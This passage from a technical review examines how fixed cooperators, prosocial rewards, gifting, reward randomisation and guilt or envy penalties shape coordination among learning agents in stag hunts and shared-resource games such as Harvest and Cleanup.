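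Another assumption is that the partner can learn. A prosocial agent that keeps hunting beside a committed forager gives up 3 points a round compared with foraging, and recovers them only if the forager eventually starts hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner doesn't adapt enough.

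## Models of imitating populations: what share of fixed cooperators is enough

Best responders that all start by foraging begin to hunt only when the share of fixed cooperators reaches p*. If p* = 0.6, a designer would have to make 60% of the population unconditional cooperators. Populations whose agents experiment, make mistakes or copy one another may need far fewer, but some of them change so slowly that the lower threshold is of little practical use.

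### Rare random switches

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) model populations whose members usually choose sensibly but occasionally choose at random. In the first model, agents move towards whichever action currently earns more. In the second, they choose their best reply to an incomplete record of what others did in the past. If agents never chose at random, a population would stay forever at the first equilibrium it reached. Because they sometimes do, it eventually leaves every equilibrium, and what matters is where it spends most of its time.

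The outcome that takes more chance switches to leave lasts longer. With 100 agents and p* = 0.6, a population of foragers needs 61 switches to hunting before hunting becomes the better choice for the rest. A population of hunters needs only 41 switches to foraging, which leave 59 hunters, before the others follow. If each agent switches at random with a small probability ε in a given round, the probability of escape is of the order of ε⁶¹ from foraging and ε⁴¹ from hunting. As ε approaches zero, escape from foraging becomes so much rarer than escape from hunting that the population spends almost all its time foraging. In any stag hunt with N agents, leaving foraging takes about p*N switches and leaving hunting about (1 − p*)N. Foraging therefore prevails whenever p* is above 1/2, which is also the condition for it to be risk-dominant.

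Now let k of the N agents be unconditional cooperators. They supply k of the hunters needed to leave foraging, so only p*N − k chance switches remain. Leaving hunting still takes (1 − p*)N. Hunting is therefore the harder outcome to leave, and wins in the long run, if

p*N − k < (1 − p*)N, which is the same as k/N > 2p* − 1

| Threshold belief p* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded share that tips best responders who all start by foraging | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
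| Seeded share above which hunting wins in the long run | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Random switches lower the required share by 1 − p*, so they help least in the hardest stag hunts.

A designer needs fewer fixed hunters when converting existing agents than when adding new ones, because adding agents leaves all the original selfish learners in the group. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) compare the two approaches in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* and prove a bound of the same form. With p* = 0.6 and 100 selfish learners, the designer has to convert 21 of them or add 26 fixed hunters.

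A group can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium that is favored in the long run. With 21 fixed hunters among 100 agents, that equilibrium is hunting, because leaving foraging takes 40 chance switches and leaving hunting takes 41. But if each of the 79 learners switches at random in one round out of a hundred, 40 of them switch in the same round less than once in 10⁵⁷ rounds. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with observing that such waits can be extremely long, and adds that they can be shorter if the population moves mainly between states that are close to one another.

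The bound also assumes that agents switch at random equally often in every state of the group. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved that any stable outcome can become the long-run outcome if the rates of random switching are chosen to favor it. For example, if learners experimented more when their rewards were low, they would leave foraging more readily than hunting, and the group would need fewer fixed hunters than 2p* − 1.

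Under some copying rules, the payoff-dominant equilibrium wins instead of the risk-dominant one. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) cites a 1996 result of this kind by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which players meet one random partner per period and copy whoever did best. If two hunters meet in the hunting-and-foraging game, they earn 2 each, more than any forager, and everyone else copies them. Two fixed hunters would then be enough for a population of any size, as soon as they met each other. If agents instead compare average payoffs over many partners, the two hunters do worse than the foragers because they nearly always hunt alone.

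### How long a takeover takes

If agents only copy one another and never switch at random, cooperation eventually takes over in any game, even a prisoner's dilemma with a single unconditional cooperator. When every ordinary agent defects, they can still copy the unconditional cooperators, but once everyone cooperates, there is no defector left to copy. The open question is how long cooperation takes to take over.

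Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, answered this question for the Moran process, a standard copying rule from population genetics. Zealots are agents that never change their action. At each step, one ordinary agent copies the action of an agent chosen from the whole population with probability proportional to payoff. With enough zealots, the time until all ordinary agents adopt the zealots' action grows in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of ordinary agents. Each agent then updates a number of times proportional to ln N, which rises only slowly with population size. With too few zealots, the time grows exponentially with N, so in a large population the takeover will never happen in practice.

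In a coordination game where players score 1 for matching and 0 for not matching, the threshold is about 0.21 zealots per ordinary agent, or 17% of the whole population (0.21 / 1.21). Nakajima and Masuda's conditions also cover stag hunts with payoffs of zero or more. Under these conditions, the threshold is 19% for Skyrms's version, where p* is 3/4, and 9% for Leibo and colleagues' version, where p* is 1/2.

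The 19% is far below the 75% that best responders would need in Skyrms's game. Agents that copy in proportion to payoff copy higher earners more often, but they still often copy someone who earns less than they do. Defectors can therefore become cooperators by copying zealots, while zealots copy no one and so never become defectors. As a result, cooperation may spread even while it pays less. The required share among imitators also depends on more than p*. The coordination game and the stag hunt of Leibo and colleagues both have a p* of 1/2, yet one requires twice as large a share as the other.

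A later model had the same exponential takeover times. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) simulated populations of 100 with zealots on only one side. In one setting, takeovers below a certain share of zealots were too slow to simulate.

### Selection strength and the critical mass

How sensitive agents are to payoff differences turns out to matter a great deal. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, varied this directly. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, and chose T and S to produce a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or Chicken, which they call Hawk and Dove. After each round of play, the model picks two agents at random, and the first copies the second with probability

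1 / (1 + e^(−β × (second agent's payoff − first agent's payoff)))

The parameter β is the selection strength. At β = 0, the agent copies half the time regardless of payoffs. If the second agent earns 0.5 more, the first copies it with a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. At β = 100, a gap of only 0.05 raises the probability to 99%.

Cardillo and Masuda simulated 10,000 agents at β = 10, where any agent could meet any other, and replaced up to half of them with unconditional cooperators. In the stag hunt, almost none of the ordinary agents cooperated when the share of unconditional cooperators was below about 15%, and all of them did above that. In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators made little difference at any share. In Chicken, the fraction of ordinary agents who cooperated fell as the share of unconditional cooperators rose, because defectors benefited from the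 extra cooperators. Best responders would show the same pattern across the three games, but they would need a larger share of unconditional cooperators in the stag hunt.

An equation for infinitely large populations explains where the jump comes from. Let x be the fraction of ordinary agents who cooperate, z the number of unconditional cooperators per ordinary agent, and Δ the amount by which a cooperator's average payoff exceeds a defector's. Cooperation spreads whenever

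(x + z) × e^(βΔ) > x

The left side reflects how often defectors copy cooperators, of whom there are x + z. The right side reflects how often cooperators copy defectors, which only the ordinary ones, x, can do. In a stag hunt with few hunters, hunting has the lower payoff, so Δ is negative and e^(βΔ) is less than 1. The unconditional cooperators can offset this while x is small, but their effect shrinks as x grows, and cooperation may stop spreading before hunting has the higher payoff. The group reaches full cooperation from any starting point only if z is large enough for the inequality to hold at every x below 1. When z is just below that value, nearly all the ordinary agents still defect, so cooperation jumps as z passes it instead of rising gradually.

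Cardillo and Masuda measure the share of unconditional cooperators in two ways. In their simulations, it is a fraction of all 10,000 agents. In their infinite-population equations, it is the ratio of unconditional cooperators to ordinary agents, as in Nakajima and Masuda's work. The table puts the stag-hunt results on one scale, and its infinite-population results are for a game with p* = 1/2.

| Stag-hunt analysis | Unconditional cooperators per ordinary agent | Share of the whole population |
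|---|---|---|
| Infinite population, β = 1 | about 0.08 | 7% |
| Infinite population, β = 10 | about 0.4 | 29% |
| Infinite population, β = 100 | no critical mass observed | – |
| Simulation of 10,000 agents, β = 10 | about 0.18 | 15% |

A large enough share of unconditional cooperators would work even at β = 100, where the value is missing. With the stag-hunt payoffs in the paper's appendix (T = 1/2 and S = −1/2), the inequality holds at every x once unconditional cooperators exceed about 45% of the population. As β rises further, the required share approaches 50%, the same share that best responders need when p* is 1/2. Best responders are therefore the strong-selection limit of these imitators, and weaker selection lowers the required share.

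Even on a common scale, the simulation tips at about half the share that the equation requires for the same β. The paper does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the simulated agents play only about ten games between updates, so chance adds noise to the payoffs they compare, which has much the same effect as a smaller β. The simulation may also have used different payoffs, since the paper doesn't state its values of T and S.

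Cardillo and Masuda also tried replicator dynamics, the infinite-population counterpart of the Moran process. In the text, they report a critical mass of 0.3 fixed cooperators per ordinary agent, or 23% of the population, in all three games and at every selection strength they tried. A table in the appendix gives different values: 0.06 for the stag hunt, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and none for Chicken. The correct values for the payoffs and selection strength given with that table can be calculated from Nakajima and Masuda's conditions. They are about 0.06 for the stag hunt and 0.25 for the other two games, or 5% and 20% of the population. A ratio of 0.3 is therefore enough in all three games, but far more than the stag hunt requires.

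Replicator dynamics can produce full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but this result depends as much on a constant added to the payoffs as on the game. The rule needs positive payoffs, so Cardillo and Masuda add slightly more than 1 to each. Among cooperators, a defector then earns about 2.54 and a cooperator about 2.04, so agents copy the defector only 25% more often. One unconditional cooperator for every four ordinary agents is enough to cancel this advantage.

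### Networks

In most real groups, agents deal with a limited set of partners. Cardillo and Masuda placed 1,000 agents on three kinds of network with an average of six neighbours each. In one, every agent had six neighbours. In another, links were random, so the number of neighbours varied moderately. The third had a few hubs with very many neighbours. Unconditional cooperators were placed at random, all other agents started as defectors, and β was 10.

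In the stag hunt, cooperation jumped at a slightly lower share of unconditional cooperators than in the population without a network. In the prisoner's dilemma, of the three networks, only the one with hubs had a critical mass, at about 25% of the population. In Chicken, the network with hubs reached almost full cooperation without any unconditional cooperators, and adding some gave defectors someone to exploit, as before.

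The effect of hubs depends on whether agents total or average their payoffs. In these runs, agents totalled their payoffs over all neighbours, so a cooperating hub could earn far more than anyone around it and attract many imitators. When Cardillo and Masuda used the average per neighbour instead, the three networks gave roughly the same results. They did not test deliberate placement, but they cite earlier work on opinion spreading in which a smaller share of zealots could produce consensus if they were well placed. The five-agent star is an extreme example of the effect of placement, since one hunter at the centre is enough for selfish best responders.

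### Prisoner's dilemmas with people and bots

Earlier work had been more optimistic about the prisoner's dilemma. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, used the payoffs R = 1 and S = P = 0, with a temptation T above 1. Agents copy in proportion to a mixture of a constant and their game payoff, in which the game payoff has weight w. With y unconditional cooperators per ordinary agent, everyone ends up cooperating if

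T ≤ 1 + y/w

For T = 1.5, this requires fixed cooperators to make up 33% of the whole population when w = 1, but only 5% when w = 0.1. Cooperation rises smoothly as their share approaches this level, unlike in the stag hunt. Weak selection also reverses the result for Chicken. At w = 0.1, Masuda found that unconditional cooperators could raise cooperation among ordinary agents well above the 50% they would reach alone. Cardillo and Masuda later found the same reversal at β = 1.

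Masuda defends fairly weak selection with evidence from a laboratory prisoner's dilemma, in which people failed to copy the best-paid player about 30% of the time. This is a reason to take the low thresholds seriously for people, but it is less relevant to selfish learners, which copy no one. The ordinary agents in these models cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because payoffs have little influence on what they do, even though defecting would earn them more. A learner that measures its own payoffs accurately would notice that defecting earns more, so the strong-selection results are a better guide to its behavior.

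Similar models now describe mixed groups of people and software. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) combines ordinary players, who imitate others, with bots that never change their strategy and make up at most half of the population. The bots usually cooperate at a level of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can mean that 90% of the bots always cooperate and the rest always defect, that every bot cooperates with probability 0.9, or that every bot cooperates partially. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bots raise cooperation when players respond weakly to payoffs. When players respond strongly and anyone can meet anyone, defection persists. Both results agree with the two earlier studies.

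Bots that cooperate only 90% of the time also resemble the "imperfect" zealots that Masuda tested, which cooperate with a fixed probability at each update and otherwise copy like ordinary agents. Lowering this probability from 1 to 0.9 hardly changed the results, whereas the number of zealots made a large difference. Slight unreliability is therefore harmless in these models, as long as it doesn't depend on what other agents are doing.

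### Prosocial agents that may play safe

Whether a prosocial-reward agent cooperates can depend on what the others do. Masuda suggested that zealots might be ordinary maximisers with a different payoff function, for whom cooperating involves no dilemma. In a stag hunt, this describes an agent whose threshold belief is zero or below, so an unconditional cooperator is the limiting case of a prosocial-reward agent. In the hunting-and-foraging game, the threshold is 0.75 × (1 − α), which reaches zero only when α = 1. If a population of best responders with α = 0.5 starts by foraging, it keeps foraging unless some agents switch at random.

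With random switches, the work of Mohammadi and colleagues shows how much this costs. Their planner changes some agents' attitude to risk, so that they put more weight on the best possible result and become readier to gamble on the payoff-dominant action. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) had already shown that this action wins in the long run if everyone is sufficiently risk-seeking. When only some agents change, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that two conditions guarantee the same outcome in a large population. If ordinary agents have threshold p*, and altered agents have a lower threshold q and make up a share s of the population, the conditions are

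s > 2p* − 1

q < the larger of 1 − p* and s/2

The proof uses the agents' attitudes only to calculate their thresholds, so the same conditions apply if a prosocial reward lowers the threshold instead. The table uses the hunting-and-foraging game, where p* is 0.75.

| Altered agents | Their threshold q | Share above which hunting wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1/3 or less | 0.5 or more | no share is enough |
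| α = 0.4 | 0.45 | 90% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| α = 0.6 | 0.3 | 60% |
| α = 2/3 or more | 0.25 or less | 50% |
| Unconditional cooperators | none | 50% |

An agent with α of at least 2/3 is as useful as an unconditional cooperator in this calculation, even though it can still settle on foraging for a while. Raising α further doesn't reduce the number of agents required. Agents with α = 0.5, the most that Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend, have to make up three-quarters of the population instead of half. Below that share, they drift back to foraging along with everyone else. These results assume that the altered rewards are permanent, although selection could also act on them.

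When there are too few strongly prosocial agents, they can split the group and lower its average payoff. With α = 0.9, their threshold is 0.075. If they make up between 15% and 50% of the population, in the long run they hunt while the others forage. At a share of 30%, the average payoff is 0.46, compared with 1 if everyone foraged. Mohammadi and colleagues find a smaller loss in their own example, a stag hunt in which p* is 2/3 and the payoffs are 4 for joint hunting and 2 for joint foraging. Altering between 4% and 33% of the agents splits the population and leaves its average payoff slightly below 2. Once the share passes one-third, everyone hunts and earns 4.

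## Training experiments in stag hunts: pairs, networks and weakest-link groups

Reinforcement learners do not know the payoffs at the start, and they do not copy successful neighbours. In 2017 Peysakhovich and Lerer trained such learners in stag hunts, giving some of them prosocial rewards. The games ranged from a single choice between two actions to video games with many steps. These experiments are still the most direct test of what one prosocial agent can do for selfish partners.

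### Pairs

The simplest experiment used the hunting-and-foraging game, with a range of payoffs for hunting alone. Each agent started from a random policy and learned by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than usual. In 5% of rounds, an agent picked its action at random. Each pair played 2,000 rounds, and Peysakhovich and Lerer averaged the behaviour of 100 pairs over the last 100 rounds.

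Selfish pairs often failed to hunt, and failed more often as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Pairs of prosocial agents (α = 0.5) did much better, and pairs with one prosocial and one selfish agent did almost as well.

The random actions can't explain the selfish pairs' failures, since they make a hunting partner forage in only about 2.5% of rounds. The difficulty lies at the start of training, when an untrained partner hunts about half the time. If g is the payoff for hunting alone, the threshold in this game is

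p* = (1 − α) × (1 − g) / (2 − g)

As g falls, a selfish agent's threshold rises towards 1, but the threshold of an agent with α = 0.5 stays below 1/2. At g = −10, for example, the thresholds are 0.92 and 0.46. So the prosocial agent favours hunting when it meets an untrained partner, however dangerous hunting alone is.

This doesn't explain why one prosocial agent does nearly as well as two. In the belief model with equal learning speeds and g = −2, 31% of pairs with one prosocial agent ended up hunting, compared with 78% of pairs with two. The gap was much narrower for the trained agents, so mixed pairs seem to have done better under policy gradient than under the belief model's learning rule.

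### Five agents on a network

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested five agents in a star network and in a fully connected group, making one agent (20%) prosocial in each case. This helped greatly when the prosocial agent was the centre of the star, but had little influence in the fully connected group.

We would expect this difference from the threshold analysis, since the centre of the star is every other agent's only partner. In the fully connected group, a reliable hunter is only one of a selfish agent's four partners. If the other three hunt half the time, the agent's partners hunt 62.5% of the time on average, which is still too low when p* is 0.75.

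Dense connections were also harmful in a recent experiment with a different game. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 selfish deep-learning agents to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their network neighbours. In randomly wired networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of each possible link exceeded 0.2. Sparser networks with longer paths between agents kept more cooperation. Unlike a stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma rewards defecting against a cooperator, so this result is weak evidence about how far a prosocial agent's influence would spread in a stag hunt.

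### The weakest-link game

In a weakest-link game, each agent chooses how much costly effort to make, and the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone receives. Groups of five coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial.

For example, suppose that five agents each choose an effort level from 1 to 5, and each agent's payoff is twice the group's lowest effort minus its own effort. Raising effort by one level increases an agent's payoff only if all four others are already at the higher level or above. For the increase to be worthwhile on average, the probability of this must exceed 50% for a selfish agent. With α = 0.5, it must exceed 25% if the agent's reward counts the others' mean payoff, and 10% if it counts their total. The table gives the actual probabilities when the others choose at random.

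| Step up in effort | Probability that all four others are at least that high |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 41% |
| From 2 to 3 | 13% |
| From 3 to 4 | 3% |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.2% |

Selfish agents therefore start by moving towards level 1. Prosocial agents that count the mean move towards level 2, and those that count the total move towards level 3. Once the group has settled on a level, no agent gains by going higher alone, as in the two-player effort game. A prosocial reward improves the outcome in this example but leaves the group well short of level 5.

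### Grid games and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer built three two-agent games on a 5 × 5 grid to test agents that must learn a whole sequence of moves. The agents saw the raw image of the board and learned by policy gradient.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, two agents move on a grid that also contains two plants and a stag. (In a Markov game, players' actions change the situation they face next.) An agent that steps on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag together, each earns 5 points, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent at every step, although Peysakhovich and Lerer note that it can never catch an agent that keeps moving away.

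In their Harvest game, which is unrelated to the common-pool game of the same name, plants appear at random, mature after a while and later die. An agent that picks a young plant earns 1 point for itself, while picking a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. Both agents do better by waiting, but only if they both wait.

In Escalation, one square lights up. If both agents step on it together, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent later breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak, and the game ends. Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game Pong. Each player earns 1 point whenever either returns the ball. If one misses, the other pays a penalty proportional to the number of returns so far, so the player who would normally score a point loses reward instead.

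Training took 200,000 episodes for the Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, 500,000 shorter ones for Escalation and 380,000 games of Pong. Across the games, agents coordinated less when the risks were higher and more when they had prosocial rewards. A single prosocial agent could also raise its own payoff in the game, so a designer who cared only about that payoff might still have reason to make the agent prosocial. However, one prosocial agent helped clearly in Harvest but hardly at all in the Markov Stag Hunt.

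Escalation responds to a prosocial reward because a prosocial agent shares the penalty its partner receives when abandoned, and that penalty grows with the streak as fast as the one the agent itself risks by continuing. If the penalty equals the length of the streak, L, and later steps are ignored, a selfish agent continues when it expects its partner to do so with a probability above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% at the first step of a streak and 90% at the ninth. For a prosocial agent with α = 0.5, the thresholds halve to 25% and 45%.

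### What agents meet while exploring

The results in Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt differ mostly because of what happens early in training. In Harvest, an agent moving at random sometimes picks a mature plant, and both agents immediately get 2 points. A prosocial agent with α = 0.5 soon has reason to leave young plants alone, because a young plant is worth only half a point to it and a mature one is worth 2. More plants then mature, and the selfish partner gets 2 points for each one that either agent picks. An agent that waits for a plant to mature and gets nothing misses out on only the 1 point that the young plant would have brought.

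In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so untrained agents usually meet it one at a time and are penalized. Both learn to avoid it before they have caught it together often enough to learn that a joint hunt is rewarding. A prosocial reward does little to prevent this. At α = 0.5, an agent's reward includes only half of its own penalty, but also half of its partner's. The partner gains nothing when the prosocial agent meets the stag alone, so the encounter lowers the agent's reward whether that reward is selfish or prosocial.

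The payoffs agents receive while exploring affect which equilibrium they reach, as do the payoffs at the two equilibria. In Harvest, Peysakhovich and Lerer varied how long plants stayed young. This left the payoffs at both equilibria unchanged but affected how often the agents coordinated, because it changed the proportion of possible policies that resulted in successful waiting.

Peysakhovich and Lerer limit their advice to games that resemble a stag hunt. In games where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, a selfish partner can learn to exploit the prosocial agent instead of cooperating with it. Even in a stag hunt, a noisier reward or a partner that doesn't adapt can cancel the benefit.

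### Gifts between selfish agents

A designer can also keep the agents' rewards selfish and give the agents a new action. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to make agents care about one another. They instead let each agent choose both whether to hunt or forage and whether to give 10 points of its own reward to the others. In a game played once, a gift always leaves the giver worse off, so no agent gives anything at equilibrium. Gifting therefore creates no new equilibria, but it can influence which one the agents reach.

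The table gives the percentage of 1,024 training runs that reached joint hunting. The payoffs are the same as in the hunting-and-foraging game, except for the lone hunter's payoff. In the groups of three and four, every agent plays against all the others and receives the average payoff.

| Game | Payoff for hunting alone | Selfish p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
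| Pair | −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Pair | −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents | −6 | 0.88 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents | −6 | 0.88 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Pair, ten rounds per game | −6 | – | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts increase hunting most when hunting alone is most dangerous, and slightly reduce it when hunting alone is least dangerous. Even with gifts, about four pairs in five fail to reach joint hunting, and gifts help less in larger groups. The version with ten rounds per game is harder to interpret, because agents can base their actions on earlier ones and gifts may create new equilibria.

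Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower risk, because a gift compensates an agent that might otherwise suffer from hunting alone. But a gift adds the same amount whether its recipient hunts or forages, so it can't change which of the two earns more in that round. Their equations for policy-gradient learners suggest that the benefit comes from the effect on the giver instead. Giving away 10 points lowers an agent's payoff so much that hunting and foraging without giving both earn more than its average. Learning then strengthens whichever of these the agent already does more often, and the difference between their payoffs matters less. An agent that starts out leaning towards hunting is therefore more likely to keep doing so. The percentages in the table come from learners that instead estimate the value of each action, so gifts may work differently for them.

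### Randomised rewards

If early penalties drive agents away from the stag, a designer could remove those penalties during training and restore them afterwards. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, do this without choosing in advance which rewards to change. They train pairs of agents in many copies of a game with randomly altered rewards, test every pair under the original rewards, and train the best pair further in the original game.

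Tang and colleagues first prove an upper bound on how often ordinary policy gradient leads to joint hunting. If two selfish agents each start with a hunting probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that they end up hunting together is at most 1 − (p*)², which is the chance that at least one of them starts above the threshold p*. This bound is 44% for the hunting-and-foraging game. It is only 2% when the payoffs are 4 for a joint hunt, 3 for deserting a hunter, 1 for joint foraging and −100 for hunting alone. They also show that if the four payoffs are instead drawn at random from −1 to 1, N independent attempts find joint hunting with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N. Ten attempts are then enough for a 99% chance, however dangerous the original game is.

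Their grid game Monster-Hunt closely resembles the Markov Stag Hunt. A monster chases the nearest agent. An agent that meets it alone loses 2 points, two agents that catch it together gain 5 points each, and apples are worth 2. Giving both agents the sum of their rewards (equivalent to α = 0.5 for each) earned less reward than randomisation did. Some of the most useful altered games gave nothing for apples and 2 or even 5 points for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained in these games learned to approach the monster, and further training under the original rewards produced the best strategy, in which the pair first meet and then advance on the monster side by side. This supports the idea that learners avoid the stag more because of lone encounters than because they lack concern for their partner. Randomisation also produced strong cooperation in a version with three agents. In Escalation,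 removing the penalty during training was enough by itself.

Shared rewards had mixed results in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could surround and eat computer-controlled cells together, but the larger agent could also eat the smaller one. When agents lost reward for losing mass, the game with shared rewards was the best of the altered games and produced steady cooperation. In another version, agents lost no reward for losing mass, so an agent that let itself be eaten increased the pair's total reward. Under fully shared rewards, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Randomising rewards and then training further earned 8.9 points per agent in this version, compared with 3.3 for the best of an equal number of ordinary training runs.

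Tang and colleagues' randomisation method requires the designer to control both agents and the game's rewards during training. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward can still be used when the designer controls only one agent and must deploy it among unfamiliar ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer also mention an older alternative, in which learners stay optimistic and discount early bad results from an action, but warn that it needs either full knowledge of the payoffs or extensive exploration in complex games.

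### Experiments from 2026

Recent work confirms that the equilibrium depends on more than concern for others. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), two agents played a stag hunt with p* = 1/2 on a 9 × 9 grid. Which equilibrium they reached depended on the risk-aversion setting, and team returns were about 60 at one equilibrium and 20 at the other. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired AI agents with simulated humans that weigh gains and losses as people do. Most pairings learned to hunt stag together, but two AI agents paired with each other always settled on hare.

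Published experiments that vary the number of prosocial-reward agents in a stag hunt still seem to use groups of at most five. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) comes closest for larger groups, but the agents it adds are fixed cooperators that head for a stag throughout the episode, whatever the others do. The remaining agents watch how others move, infer which prey each is after, and simulate which target would give the highest reward, rather than learning from rewards over many games. A hare is worth 1 to a lone hunter, and a stag is worth 5 for each hunter required to catch it.

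| Hunters needed to catch a stag | Effect of adding committed stag hunters on the group's payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Lowers it |
| 3–4 | A few raise it, but too many lower it |
| 5–6 | Every increase raises it |
| 7 or more | No improvement until there is a critical mass |

When two hunters were enough to catch a stag, the planners coordinated without help, and the committed agents' inability to change target was a handicap. When seven or more had to arrive together, a few committed agents spent the episode waiting beside a stag that no one else came to. When three were needed, groups required a much higher proportion of committed agents in 10-step episodes than in 50-step ones, because the planners had less time to notice where the others were going.

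Huang and colleagues tested 10-step episodes in which all agents were equally committed. When a stag took three to seven hunters to catch, groups did best if agents pursued one for only about the first half of the episode and then planned freely. In groups with mixed levels of commitment, the most committed agents usually earned less than the more flexible ones, so part of the group's gain came at their expense.

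Training agents on a reward for the whole group's success doesn't guarantee that they will choose stag in a game they weren't trained on. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine copies of itself, all given the same reward for the team's result. They then tested versions from different stages of training in a stag hunt that was not used in training. Eight agents played three rounds, and a hunt succeeded only if at least six chose stag. As training progressed, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

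If each agent had independently chosen to hunt 56% of the time, about 24% of hunts would have succeeded, but 49% did. Some groups must therefore have hunted reliably while others gave up. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that too few others would join, which is the fear motive of a stag hunt, but it did not become more openly self-interested. Zarov and colleagues had rewarded the model for its team's results in other tasks, but this did not make it more willing to rely on its partners in a new task.

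## Training experiments in shared-resource games: guilt, envy and social value orientation

In a stag hunt, a selfish learner earns more by cooperating once enough of its partners cooperate. It has less reason to cooperate in shared-resource games, because a player can often profit from the restraint or labour of others. Much of the work on prosocial rewards in such games uses Harvest and Cleanup, the two apple-gathering games introduced earlier, or later versions of them.

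### The two games

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. A picked apple takes about 20 steps on average to grow back in a full patch and about 200 in a nearly bare one, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A player who takes one of the last apples gains a point immediately, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone later.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Waste appears with 50% probability at each step until it covers 40% of the water, and at about that level no apples grow. The river starts in this state, so nobody earns anything until someone leaves the apple field to clean.

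Each hit from the beam that players use to fine one another takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, so the group loses 51 points, the same loss as leaving 51 apples uneaten. A player who misses loses no points.

Groups of five selfish learners did badly in both games when Hughes and colleagues trained them in 2018, and the fining beam did not help. In later runs by McKee and colleagues, selfish agents at first fined one another so often that their returns were negative, but they quickly learned to stop. A selfish agent that fines an over-harvester alone gives up reward to impose the fine, while most of the benefit goes to others. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in other games, where giving ordinary learners a punishing action often fails to produce cooperation.

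### Guilt and envy in groups of five

Hughes and colleagues penalized their agents either for being ahead of others (guilt) or for being behind (envy), based on running totals of rewards in which older rewards counted less. The two penalties had almost opposite effects.

When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose well above that of selfish learners. A guilty agent can shrink its penalty fastest by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Whether leaving an apple alone helps anyone there depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples around it, so guilt gives a noisy signal.

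Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, however, one envious agent among four selfish learners (20% of the group) was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined the agents that took too much, and they learned to take less. The fines cancelled much of the value of the extra apples.

The best coefficients in the search were a = 5 for envy and b = 0.05 for guilt. At a = 5, an agent that has fallen behind gains more from fining than it loses. Suppose one other player's running total is 10 points above the envious agent's. With four other players, the envy penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points at every step. A fine takes 50 points off the target's total and removes the whole penalty. The envious agent loses 1 point for issuing the fine, which may also increase its envy penalty towards the other three players by up to 3.75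 points per step.

Hughes and colleagues write in one passage that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must be guilty. They also call guilty agents "quite exploitable". This may be because the reward formula applies the guilt penalty only when an agent is ahead of another player. A guilty agent that cleans alongside selfish players who never clean soon falls behind them, and from then on its reward is the same as a selfish learner's.

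### Why one envious agent can be enough

A simple model in the paper's appendix makes the contrast clearer. In the short term, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d, whatever the others do. Let x be the share of the group that cooperates. A guilty defector is ahead of the group average by (d − c)x, so its reward is

d − b(d − c)x

A cooperator is ahead of no one and still gets c. Cooperating is therefore better when bx is greater than 1, that is, when the share of cooperators exceeds 1/b. Guilt turns the short-term choice into a stag hunt. With b = 2, for example, a guilty agent cooperates only if more than half of the group does.

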